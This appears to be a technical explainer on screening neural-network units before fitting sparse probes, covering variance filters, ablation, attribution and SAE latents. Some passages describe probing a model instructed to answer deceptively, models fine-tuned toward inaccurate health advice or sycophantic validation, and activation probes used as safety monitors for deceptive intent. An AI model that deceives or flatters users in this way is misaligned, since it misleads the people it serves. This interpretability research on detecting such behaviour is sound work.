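# Feature screening before sparse probing, and the causally important units it can drop

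## How units are screened before a sparse probe is fitted

Feature screening is the removal of candidate variables before a statistical model is fitted to the rest. In research on the insides of neural networks, the candidates are the values of a network's internal units. The model is often a sparse probe, a small linear classifier that uses a handful of units to predict some property of the input (the text is French, the verb is in the past tense). One layer of a language model can have more than ten thousand units, so researchers often discard most of them using a rule that is fast to compute, then fit the probe to the rest. This does little harm if the only goal is a good classifier. But the rule may remove units that have a large effect on the network's output, which can mislead readers who assume that the probe's units are the ones the network relies on.

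### Neurons, the residual stream and SAE latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Layer after layer then adds to that vector, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update that one layer makes, leaving out normalisation, as

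h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention part moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately and computes W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ maps the stream into a much wider vector, σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and W₂ maps the result back. An MLP neuron is one entry of the wide vector σ(W₁h′ + b₁). Its activation at each token is a single number, and it affects the rest of the model only through its column of W₂.

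Researchers use the word "neuron" differently, which causes some confusion. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for any single dimension of any component's output. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, do the same, so their 9,216 "neurons" are residual-stream dimensions, 768 from each of the 12 layers of BERT, an older text encoder. They note that other researchers reserve the word for MLP neurons, where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately and so distinguishes it from an arbitrary direction. It is safer to call any candidate a "unit" and keep "neuron" for the MLP kind. The distinction matters for screening because scoring coordinates one at a time makes more sense where individual coordinates are meaningful.

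A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on the activations of another network. It encodes an activation vector h as a longer vector z = σ(W_in h + b_in), whose entries are called latents, and reconstructs h as a sum of learned directions weighted by those entries. Standard training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The penalty keeps most latents at zero for any given token. A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero. Many latents hardly ever fire. Barez and colleagues put these dead latents at up to 10–50% of all latents in a poorly tuned SAE, and give a firing rate below 0.01% as one possible definition.

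### The labelled data and the probe

A probing dataset is a collection of texts or tokens, each with a label. Blicharz and Grunwald used 3,750 human-written and 3,750 machine-written texts for each of six text generators. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on SAE design, uses 35 yes/no tasks, including professions and programming languages, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples per task. The choice of negative examples affects which units appear relevant. If every French text is a parliamentary speech and every other text is a novel, the probe and any screen that uses the labels will treat a unit that responds to parliamentary speech as a French unit.

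A linear probe takes the vector a of d activations on one example and predicts its label y, +1 or −1, as the sign of w·a + b. A k-sparse probe allows at most k non-zero entries in w. Logistic regression, the usual fitting procedure, minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·a + b))) over the training examples.

Choosing which k units to use is the hard part, because 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples, too many to try them all. Some researchers rank the units by a simple score and take the top k. Others add an L1 penalty to the probe's loss, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer units.

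The score on held-out examples is the one that matters. Accuracy is a suitable metric when the classes are balanced, but F1 is better when positives are rare. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and recall R is the share of actual positives that it finds. If 5% of tokens are positive, a classifier that labels every token negative has 95% accuracy but zero recall.

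### From activations to a result

*ICA Lens* (2026) describes the sparse-probing test from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs, which follows the usual order of steps. The researcher runs the model on each article, records the residual stream at one layer and masks special tokens, then averages each feature's activations over the remaining tokens to get one vector per article. The researcher next ranks the features by how well their training-set means separate the two classes, fits a linear probe on the top k, and scores it on held-out articles. In this version, the ranking alone selects the features. Often, an initial screen keeps a larger set, and a later procedure chooses among those features.

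Averaging a latent's activations over a passage changes the values that the screen compares. Suppose one latent fires at strength 8 on a single token of a 200-token passage and is silent elsewhere, so its mean is 0.04 and its maximum is 8. Another fires at 0.1 on every token, so its mean and maximum are both 0.1. The steady latent is larger after averaging, but the occasional one is 80 times larger after taking the maximum. The order of pooling and screening therefore belongs in the methods section. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that max-pooling always came before the cut to the top latents by difference of class means, and that 1,000 latents was a broadly optimal number to keep. The *AbsTopK* experiments found averaging slightly better than taking the maximum, but they compared how well the probes classify, not which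 latents the screen drops.

### Why researchers screen

The most obvious reason to screen units first is to save computation. A study may cover hundreds of properties and dozens of layers, and the better selection methods are slow on wide layers. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, add that classifiers on large vectors are cumbersome to train, inefficient to run and may perform worse when labels are scarce.

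When labels are scarce, a probe fitted to all units can overfit. Put the activations in a matrix X with n rows (examples) and d columns (units). If d is at least n and the rows are linearly independent, the equation Xw = y has a solution for every possible y, including shuffled labels. A probe can then fit its training data perfectly and be useless on new data. Blicharz and Grunwald had 9,216 units and 7,500 examples per generator, of which five-fold cross-validation leaves 6,000 for training. They fitted the probe to all 9,216 units and relied on a strong L1 penalty. Between 45 and 62 units per generator were selected in at least 80% of their runs, and probes on those units alone reached 86.5–97.2% accuracy. Screening is therefore not the only way to limit overfitting, and reducing computation is probably the more important reason for it in practice.

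The remaining concern is that units can correlate with the label by chance. Suppose 10,000 units are unrelated to the label and vary independently of one another. With 100 labelled examples, at least one unit can be expected to have a correlation of 0.38 or more with the label, in either direction. Cutting the pool to 1,024 units without using the labels lowers that figure to about 0.32, a modest reduction for discarding nine-tenths of the units. Cutting it with the same labels does not lower the figure, because the unit with the strongest chance correlation ranks near the top and is kept. A screen that uses labels therefore has to run on the training examples only.

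### Screens that use labels and screens that do not

An unsupervised screen uses activations but not labels. The most common rules remove units with little variance, or latents that fire too rarely or too often. These rules are also used outside probing. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of SAEs for image models, selects latents worth explaining by setting a minimum firing frequency and then keeping the 200 with the highest mean activation. An unsupervised screen can also remove duplicates. Dalvi and colleagues cluster neurons by their correlations to filter out redundant ones, and only then use labels to pick a minimal set.

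A marginal screen scores each unit alone against the label. The simplest score for unit j is the difference of class means,

s_j = (mean of a_j over positive examples) − (mean of a_j over negative examples),

often in absolute value. Mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, is an alternative. "Marginal" refers to the scoring of one unit at a time. Suppose one neuron's activation is a large fluctuation unrelated to the label plus a faint trace of the label, and a second neuron carries the same fluctuation and nothing else. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the trace, so a linear probe that has both can separate the classes perfectly. Alone, the first neuron scores low and the second scores about zero, and a marginal screen can drop both.

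The two kinds of screen wrongly remove different units. A variance filter can remove a low-variance neuron that tracks the label exactly. A marginal screen keeps that neuron if its score adjusts for scale, but it removes a high-variance neuron that is equally active in both classes, even if the model depends heavily on it.

Published pipelines often combine label-free filters with marginal screening. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE latents related to properties such as civility in remarks at city council meetings. They started from SAEs with about 16,000 or 131,000 latents and dropped those with zero variance, as well as those that activate in more than 1% of the training data or more than 70% of the corpus. They also dropped latents whose published descriptions contained words such as "punctuation" or "code",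 a rule that uses neither activations nor labels. For the marginal step, they rescaled each latent to unit variance, kept the 16 to 256 with the largest absolute difference in class means, and fitted an L1 probe to those. A cap of 256 keeps about 0.2% of the larger dictionary.

Other combinations are harder to classify. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) excludes constant latents, which is a light unsupervised screen, and then selects 1, 20 or 100 of the rest by mutual information, which is a marginal one. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* (2026) scores each neuron by comparing its variance on positive examples with its variance on reference examples. The score uses only variances, but it depends on labels and so counts as marginal. The top 2,048 of 6,144 neurons are kept for every dataset. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs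 Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026), which studies an image classifier, describes three successive cuts. The first removes the quarter of neurons with the lowest variance, the second keeps the 100 most correlated with the classifier's confidence, and the third keeps the 50 of those with the highest variance. The second cut uses the model's own output instead of a human label, so it comes closer to measuring what matters to the model, though it still measures only correlation.

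### Ablation and causal importance

To find out whether a model depends on a unit, researchers change the unit's activation and watch the output. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference set of inputs. Barez and colleagues give the general form: for an input x, the causal importance of a unit is

s(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with the unit's activation replaced),

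where f is the model and M is a single number computed from its output, such as the gap between its scores for the right and the wrong answer. Averaging over many inputs gives the importance for a task. "Causally important" is therefore incomplete until someone states the output, the replacement value and the inputs. A neuron can matter greatly for finishing French sentences and not at all for finishing Python code.

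Whether a neuron appears causally important can depend on the value used to replace its activation. If a neuron's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 and averages 5, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to M, then zero ablation lowers M by about 2, while mean ablation changes it by at most 0.04. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, describes zero ablation as removing both the average and the input-dependent variation, and mean ablation as removing only the variation. Neither method is definitive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. A large zero-ablation effect may partly reflect the model's response to an activation it never normally produces.

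How much the choice matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical contrast and compared the drops in performance under the two methods. The drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families whose mean activations lie near zero. In GPT-2, where the means often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

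### A layer of 10,000 neurons

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a layer's 10,000 MLP neurons represent "this text is French". The researcher ranks the neurons by difference of class means, keeps the top 1,024 and discards the other 8,976. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used the same cap on layers as large as this one and larger. The researcher then fits a 5-sparse probe to the remaining neurons, and it reaches, say, an F1 of 0.93 on held-out text. The researcher reports the five neurons' indices and the F1 score.

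Suppose that neuron 7,204 is among the discarded neurons. It is about equally active on French and English text, so its class means hardly differ and it ranked near the bottom. But the model needs it to predict the next word in both languages, and ablating it would badly damage the model's French. The fitted weights and the F1 depend only on the labels and the 1,024 surviving columns of activations. If the 8,976 discarded neurons were replaced with inert ones and the survivors' activations stayed the same, every figure in the write-up would be unchanged.

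One way to check the screen is to fit another probe to all 10,000 neurons and compare the scores. If they are similar, screening has done little harm to prediction. But a neuron can affect the output without predicting the label. Neuron 7,204 predicts almost nothing about the label, so including it would not raise the second score, and the check would miss its loss. The check can also miss the loss of neurons that do predict the label, because other neurons carry the same information. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects false statements by language models, compared its selected neurons with random sets from the same layers, using 250 sets at each of seven sizes from 4 to 256. Selection helped when very few neurons were used, but random sets of a few hundred recovered much of the signal.

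Blicharz and Grunwald found similar redundancy when they replaced their selected units with average values in the input to a separate probe on all 9,216 units. The probe kept most of its accuracy. With that much duplication, a probe should score well after screening almost regardless of which units the screen removed. Finding neuron 7,204 requires a list of the 8,976 discarded neurons and an intervention on the model itself.

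## Deciding whether the screen must keep predictive or causal units

If the screen drops neuron 7,204, a researcher building a detector of French text loses nothing, but one who plans to switch off "French neurons" and watch the model's French deteriorate loses one of the neurons most worth testing. Researchers should choose between these goals before setting any threshold or cap, because the two goals call for different scores.

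For prediction, the units the screen keeps only need to carry enough information about the label as a group. The screen can therefore drop duplicates, and comparing held-out scores with and without screening is a fair test of it.

A researcher who wants to change the model's output needs a screen that keeps every unit with a large effect on it, even if the unit is equally active in both classes. Keeping only one of two duplicate units is no longer safe, because the output may depend on only one of them. The score therefore has to include information from interventions or gradients about how the output responds when a unit changes.

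Many studies mix the two goals. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, observe that researchers usually find SAE latents by how their activations vary with some behaviour, then use those latents for ablation or steering (adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations). Guo and colleagues work out when activation evidence can support that use and measure how inaccurate it tends to be.

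### Attribution

Write H for the activations at every token position after the first, joined into one long vector, and F(H) for an output of the model, here the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention replaces H with H + Δ(H), where Δ(H) is the edit. Its attribution is

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where E is the average over prompts and ∇F(H) is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate of H changes. Steering at the last token applies the same edit to every prompt, a fixed multiple of the latent's direction d_j. Zero ablation applies the edit −z_j d_j at each position, where z_j is the latent's activation there, so the edit vanishes wherever the latent is silent. Suppose a latent fires once on a prompt, with activation 3, and the log-probability rises by 0.2 per unit of activation. That prompt then contributes −0.6 to the average.

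Attribution takes less compute than ablation. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, and a dot product then gives a score for each latent, whereas ablation takes a separate forward pass per latent. But the attribution estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant throughout the edit.

### What activation data leave open

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 5 on every prompt in the dataset. One model could have the output F = x₁ and another F = x₁ + 100(x₂ − 5). They give the same output on every prompt, so all correlations, class means and probe weights are the same. Setting the second neuron to zero doesn't change the first model's output but lowers the second's by 500.

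Guo and colleagues prove the general version. Let V be the span of the differences between observed activation vectors. Take any vector ζ perpendicular to V, and add ζ · (x − a) to the model's response, where a is one of the observed vectors. The extra term is zero on all the observed data, but it adds ζ to the gradient everywhere. This shifts the attribution by ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū has any component outside V, a suitable ζ can make the attribution any real number. Any score that uses only activations and the outputs or labels that go with them has the same limitation.

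The clearest case is a unit that never varies in the probing data. A variance filter removes it first, even though the data contain no information about what the model would do without it.

The result is limited in scope because it treats the model's response as unknown, whereas a researcher with access to the weights can compute the gradient. It also matters most for small datasets. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the observed differences spanned at most ten dimensions, and in the median case more than 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside those dimensions. A few thousand varied texts would leave fewer directions unexplored. However, a probe can also mislead about edits inside V.

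### Why a probe's coefficient can mislead

To compare a probe with attribution, Guo and colleagues turn the probe into a forecast. They regress the output on a latent's score (the activation vector projected onto the latent's direction) and multiply the slope by the average change that the edit makes to that score. Call the result ρ. They show that

ρ − α = s + c − e

holds exactly. They call s the Stein residual, c the omitted-variable term and e the edit-gradient covariance.

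The omitted-variable term is the most relevant to screening. In the paper's example, two units always have the same activation, H = (X, X), and the output equals the second unit, F = x₂. The probe uses only the first unit. In the data, the output rises by 1 whenever the first unit does, so the probe has a slope of 1 and predicts that raising the first unit by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising the first unit alone does nothing, because the dot product of the gradient (0, 1) and the edit (1, 0) is 0. The prediction is wrong because the two units always move together in the data, in the pattern (1, 1), while the edit moves only the first. The difference between the pattern and the edit is (0, 1), and its dot product with the gradient gives c = 1, which is the whole gap between the predicted and actual effects.

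A marginal screen gives these two units identical scores. A filter that removes duplicates keeps one of them, but the activations don't show which one the model uses. Dropping either unit doesn't hurt prediction, but a filter that picks at random has an even chance of dropping the only one that affects the output.

The Stein residual appears when the response is curved. If X is −1 or 1 with equal probability and F = x³, the line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the gradient at both points is 3. The forecast for raising X by 1 is therefore 1 and the attribution is 3, so the Stein residual s is 1 − 3 = −2.

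The edit-gradient covariance is nonzero when the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together across prompts. It is zero for steering, where the edit is fixed, but it can be large when a researcher ablates a latent that rarely fires. In the third example, X is 0 or 2 with equal probability, F = x²/4, and the intervention is zero ablation. The slope is 1/2 and the average edit is −1, so the probe's predicted effect is −1/2. The gradient x/2 is 0 at x = 0, where the edit is 0, and 1 at x = 2, where the edit is −2, so the attribution is −1.

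In the same calculation, real ablation changes the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, so the average change is −1/2. The probe is right and attribution is wrong by a factor of two, because the gradient shrinks on the way from 2 to 0. Attribution does much better than the probe in the experiments, but it is still an approximation.

### The gap in four language models

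Guo and colleagues tested four language models, each with one published SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks that ranged from country capitals and antonyms to two-digit subtraction. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to measure effects. For most analyses, they selected latents with FDFI, a feature-importance method that needs only activations and outputs. They applied FDFI only to latents whose firing rates fell within set limits, which left 329 to 679 latents per model, so even this study covers only latents that passed an unsupervised screen.

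The table gives their main results. The two sign columns show how often each forecast matched the sign of the real change when they ablated one latent at a time, excluding ablations that had no effect. The last column counts latent-task pairs with a real attribution under zero ablation but a near-zero forecast from the probe.

| Model | Latent-task pairs | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Real attribution, near-zero probe forecast |
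|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The first column of percentages means that the probe's coefficient was typically 22 to 36 times the attribution. With so few prompts per group, noisy slopes alone could produce some of this gap. Guo and colleagues simulated slopes that equalled the attribution plus sampling noise, and in every model the observed median ratio of attribution to coefficient was lower than all 20,000 simulated ones. They also steered 380 pairs, chosen for their large probe coefficients, by small amounts, and attribution was closer than the coefficient to the real effect every time.

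The probe's 17–35% is below the 50% expected from a coin toss partly because a forecast of no change is scored as a wrong sign. The probe forecasts no change whenever the latent doesn't fire at the final token, the only position the probe uses. This also explains nearly all of the last column, where 213 of the 217 pairs involve a latent that never fires at that position.

Averaging over positions, as many sparse-probing pipelines do, cut the share of pairs for which the probe misses the edit altogether to 2% or less. But attribution was still typically only 6–30% of the forecast, and the two had opposite signs for 16–54% of pairs. These probes predicted the model's own log-probability, whereas a sparse probe usually predicts a human label such as "this text is French". Such a label is less directly tied to the model's output, so there is little reason to expect a sparse probe's coefficients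 to do better.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. A cap of 20 would have kept the top-ranked latent and dropped the one with the larger effect. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their aggregate results, using a rule that favoured attribution, so it is only an illustration.

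### Ablating the latents behind a probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablated the latents behind a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 latents of one SAE by |w · d_i|, the alignment between the probe's weights and the latent's direction, and separately by the average size of the gradient of the model's True-minus-False score with respect to the latent's activation. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The rankings are therefore related, but most of the latents on either list are missing from the other.

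They then ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False":

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Selected by a mask using alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Top of the probe-alignment list | 6.1% |
| Top of the gradient list | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The weak result for the gradient list does not necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, because a raw gradient, unlike an attribution, does not account for how active the latent is. Ablating a latent that never fires changes nothing, however large its gradient.

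The mask's success is more surprising. Tiwari and colleagues trained it to reconstruct the probe's output from each latent's contribution (its alignment multiplied by its activation) and used no gradients. So a predictive score can find causal latents. It probably helped that the model uses the probe's direction. Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, barely more than removing the mask's 16 latents.

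This result comes from one model, one layer and one task. The gap was also narrower when the rankings were built on half of the statements and tested on the other half: latents high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number that ranked high only for the probe.

### Latents that respond to a concept and latents that produce it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest a reason why activation scores often select latents with little effect. They use the logit lens, which projects a latent's direction directly onto the model's vocabulary, to list the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt and measure the rise in the probability of the best-ranked token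 on the list, weighted by that token's rank.

Among 2,600 latents from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, while latents in between tended to score low on both. A layer-8 latent that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately made the model write a coherent sentence about hair. A screen that selects latents active on the word "hair" could easily miss this latent.

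Dropping latents with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and made steering with the rest more successful. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over previously published scores on AxBench, a steering benchmark. The gains were smaller against their own rerun without the filter, where the strictest filter raised the SAE steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 21%). Prompting alone scores about 1.07 at either layer.

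The output score is not a general measure of causal importance either, because it reflects only how much a latent promotes the tokens on its own list. A middle-layer latent that acts through later layers might score near zero even if the model depends on it. The score is useful for choosing which latents to steer, but much less useful for deciding which latents are safe to discard.

### Selecting by attribution

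A common compromise is to screen by activation, then test the remaining units for effects on the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), for example, describes keeping the 300 latents whose firing frequency differs most between task prompts and neutral ones, then discarding those that barely change the output distribution when steered. The second step cannot recover a latent that the first dropped.

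Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, acknowledge this problem in earlier work at OpenAI. That work compared a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning, kept the latents whose activations differed most, and steered with each of them. They now rank latents by attribution from the start. For latent i at token t, the score is

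δ = −(g_t · d_i)((a_t − ā) · d_i),

where g_t is the gradient of the loss on a given completion, a_t is the activation vector and ā is its average over many prompts. The score is large when the latent's direction is more active than usual and pushes the model towards that completion. They average it over tokens and take the difference between completions with and without the bad behaviour. Their SAEs typically have 2 million latents, far too many to ablate one by one.

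Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the two rankings on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of completions, and on one that sometimes validates users' beliefs when it should not, using 148 pairs. On both models, more of the top 100 latents by attribution could steer the behaviour than of the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. They explain that ranking by gradient finds latents that could cause a completion, while ranking by attribution finds those that were also active at the time. That fits the weak result for the gradient list in the true/false experiment.

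Guo and colleagues made the comparison closest to a screening decision. They selected up to ten latents per task by each of several rules, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference of class means, the simplest marginal screen, in 24 of the 28, though on Gemma-2-2B the average effects were about the same. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23, but the average advantage was within the sampling uncertainty.

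So the difference of class means can be of some use for finding causal latents. This test somewhat favored it, though, because the classes were the prompts in the top and bottom thirds of the model's own log-probabilities. Human labels have no such built-in connection to the output.

Attribution also becomes less reliable as the edit grows. In a separate comparison, again over 28 combinations, it identified the candidate with the strongest steering response in all 28 when the step was one standard deviation of the latent's score. This fell to 16 when the step equalled the latent's maximum activation, and to 5 at five times that maximum, where random guessing would get about 3.

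### When prediction is enough

A screen used for monitoring may not need to keep causal units. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how researchers have adapted probes into safety monitors that detect high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. Such a monitor reuses activations that the model computes anyway. It should miss few cases and raise few false alarms, but the units that trigger the alarm don't have to affect the model's answer. Discarding units aggressively can even help, because it reduces the compute needed to run the monitor. Barez and colleagues note that SAEs with small dictionaries can be preferable for this purpose.

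The exception is a monitor that has to work on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer correctly on five tasks. They also tested inputs changed in ways that should not affect the answer, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign. On these inputs, their best method, which used features with a known causal role, beat earlier baselines by 13.84% in average AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a score separates two classes. Causal features have a natural advantage in predicting the model's own success. It is less clear that they would help detect a property of the input, such as whether it is in French.

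Activation scores also remain useful for finding candidates, as Guo and colleagues accept. They take little compute, and they tie a unit to a concept, which attribution does not do. If the model needs a punctuation neuron to finish French sentences, attribution will rank that neuron highly even though it has nothing to do with French in particular. Problems arise when a researcher treats the top of an activation ranking as the final choice. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the top k latents by statistical score alone is suboptimal for steering across several methods and tasks, and proposes adding latents whose directions resemble the probe's.

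A researcher who needs both predictive and causal units can score every unit both ways before discarding any, and keep those that rank high on either score. In the layer of 10,000 neurons, these could be the top 1,024 by difference of class means plus a few hundred by attribution for next-word prediction on French text. Neuron 7,204 would then have a good chance of passing the screen. The probe will probably still give it no weight, so the write-up should list the two groups separately.

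## Setting a variance filter

A variance filter removes the units whose activations change least across a dataset. If unit j has activation a_s on example s and average ā over n examples, its variance is

v_j = (1/n) Σ (a_s − ā)².

The filter discards either every unit with v_j below a threshold or a fixed percentage of units, those with the lowest v_j. It needs one pass over the data and no labels, gradients or ablations. It seems harmless because a unit that hardly changes should carry little information about the input.

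That reasoning is wrong for prediction, because a probe can multiply a small signal by a large weight. If a neuron's activation is 0.01 on French text and 0 on everything else, its variance is at most 0.000025, yet it identifies French perfectly. The filter is better justified when the goal is to keep causally important units, but that justification depends on conditions that real networks only partly meet.

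### When variance measures the cost of losing a unit

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, works out those conditions. Replace a unit's activation with a constant c on every example. To second order, the average change in the loss is the average of

g_s(c − a_s) + ½h_s(c − a_s)²,

where g_s is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's activation on example s, and h_s is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. Now assume that every slope is zero and every curvature equals the same positive number α. The average change becomes

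(α/2)(v_j + (c − ā)²).

The loss rises least when the constant is the unit's mean, c = ā, and the increase is then (α/2)v_j. If α is also the same for every unit in the layer, ranking units by variance ranks them by how much mean ablation raises the loss.

Setting c = 0 in the same formula gives the damage from zero ablation, (α/2)(v_j + ā²). In the earlier example of a neuron that stays close to 5, v_j is at most 0.01 but ā² is 25. So even when every assumption holds, a variance filter can discard a unit that is very damaging to zero-ablate. Massive activations, the very large and nearly constant values in a few residual-stream dimensions, are an extreme case.

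Zero slopes are a strong assumption. The average of g_s(ā − a_s) is the attribution of mean ablation, so a variance filter leaves out attribution entirely. If the network has biases, this average should be close to zero over the training data by the end of training, because otherwise a small change to the unit's outgoing weights or to the next bias would lower the loss. The average need not be close to zero on French text alone, or for an output other than the loss, such as the gap between the scores of two answers. The slopes are zero on any data if the researcher measures how far the output moves from the original model's output, since that distance is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed.

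### Weighting variance by the outgoing weights

Equal curvature is harder to defend, because a unit's effect depends on its outgoing weights as well as its activation. Suppose that the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible output, equal a_s w_j plus terms that do not involve unit j, where w_j is the vector of the unit's outgoing weights. Replacing a_s with c moves the logits by w_j(c − a_s). The average squared length of this movement is again smallest at c = ā, where it equals

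v_j‖w_j‖².

Asiaee calls the resulting ranking logit-distortion scoring, or the logit score for short. The table compares it with plain variance for two made-up units and, in the last row, a rescaled copy of unit B.

| Unit | Standard deviation | Norm of outgoing weights | Variance | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| B, rescaled by 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.0 |

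Unit A has a hundred times the variance of unit B, so a variance filter discards B first. But B has a larger effect on the logits. Replacing B with its mean moves them by a root-mean-square distance of 1, compared with 0.5 for A.

The logit score is exact only when every step between the unit and the logits is linear. A transformer has at least a normalisation step in between, and usually many layers. For an MLP neuron, a researcher can use the neuron's column of W₂ as w_j. The score is then the average squared change in what the MLP adds to the residual stream, which later layers may amplify or cancel. For an SAE latent, w_j is the latent's learned direction. Many SAEs fix the length of these directions at 1, and the two scores then agree. A residual-stream dimension has no single column of outgoing weights, because each later layer applies its own weights to it.

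### Rescaling a unit without changing the network

A unit's plain variance can also change while the network's function stays the same. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number s multiplies its output by s. So if we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by s and divide its outgoing weights by s, the network computes exactly the same function, but the unit's variance becomes s² times as large. Its logit score stays the same, because ‖w_j‖² shrinks by the same factor. In the table, rescaling B by 20 raises its variance from 0.25 to 100, so the filter now keeps B and discards A.

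Many current language models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use a gated MLP, in which a neuron's activation is a product:

a_j = σ(p_j · x)(u_j · x).

Here x is the MLP's input, p_j is row j of the gate projection and u_j is row j of the up-projection. The function σ is usually a smooth curve for which σ(sz) differs from sσ(z), so rescaling the gate row would change what the network computes. The up-projection, however, enters linearly. Replacing u_j with su_j gives

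σ(p_j · x)(su_j · x) = sa_j,

and dividing the neuron's column of the down-projection by s restores its original contribution to the residual stream. This works for any nonzero s, including negative numbers, and for any σ. In principle, then, the variance of a neuron in a gated MLP is as arbitrary as that of a ReLU unit.

Asiaee tested the ReLU case on two image classifiers, a small convolutional network with 256 units in its last hidden layer and a ResNet-56 with 64. Asiaee multiplied each unit's activation by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. Asiaee selected the top half of the units before and after this rescaling and measured the Jaccard overlap of the two selections, which is the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Two random halves have an overlap of about 1/3, because they share about a quarter of the units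 and together contain about three-quarters.

The variance filter's overlap was 0.346 on the convolutional network and 0.374 on the ResNet, which is about chance level. The logit score's overlap was 1.000 on both, which follows from the algebra. Narrowing the range of factors to 0.1–10 raised the variance filter's overlap only slightly, to 0.371 and 0.389.

The unstable selection also affected behaviour. Asiaee replaced half of the convolutional network's units with their means, then swapped activations between images and checked whether the reduced network gave the same answers as the full one. The rate of agreement was 0.131 higher when the logit score chose the units to keep.

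Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such extreme scales. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, favours the scaling at which a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, so units with large outgoing weights tend to have large variances too. The test shows that the function a network computes doesn't determine its units' variances, but it doesn't measure how well variance ranks the units of an unmodified network.

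### Results from pruning and ablation

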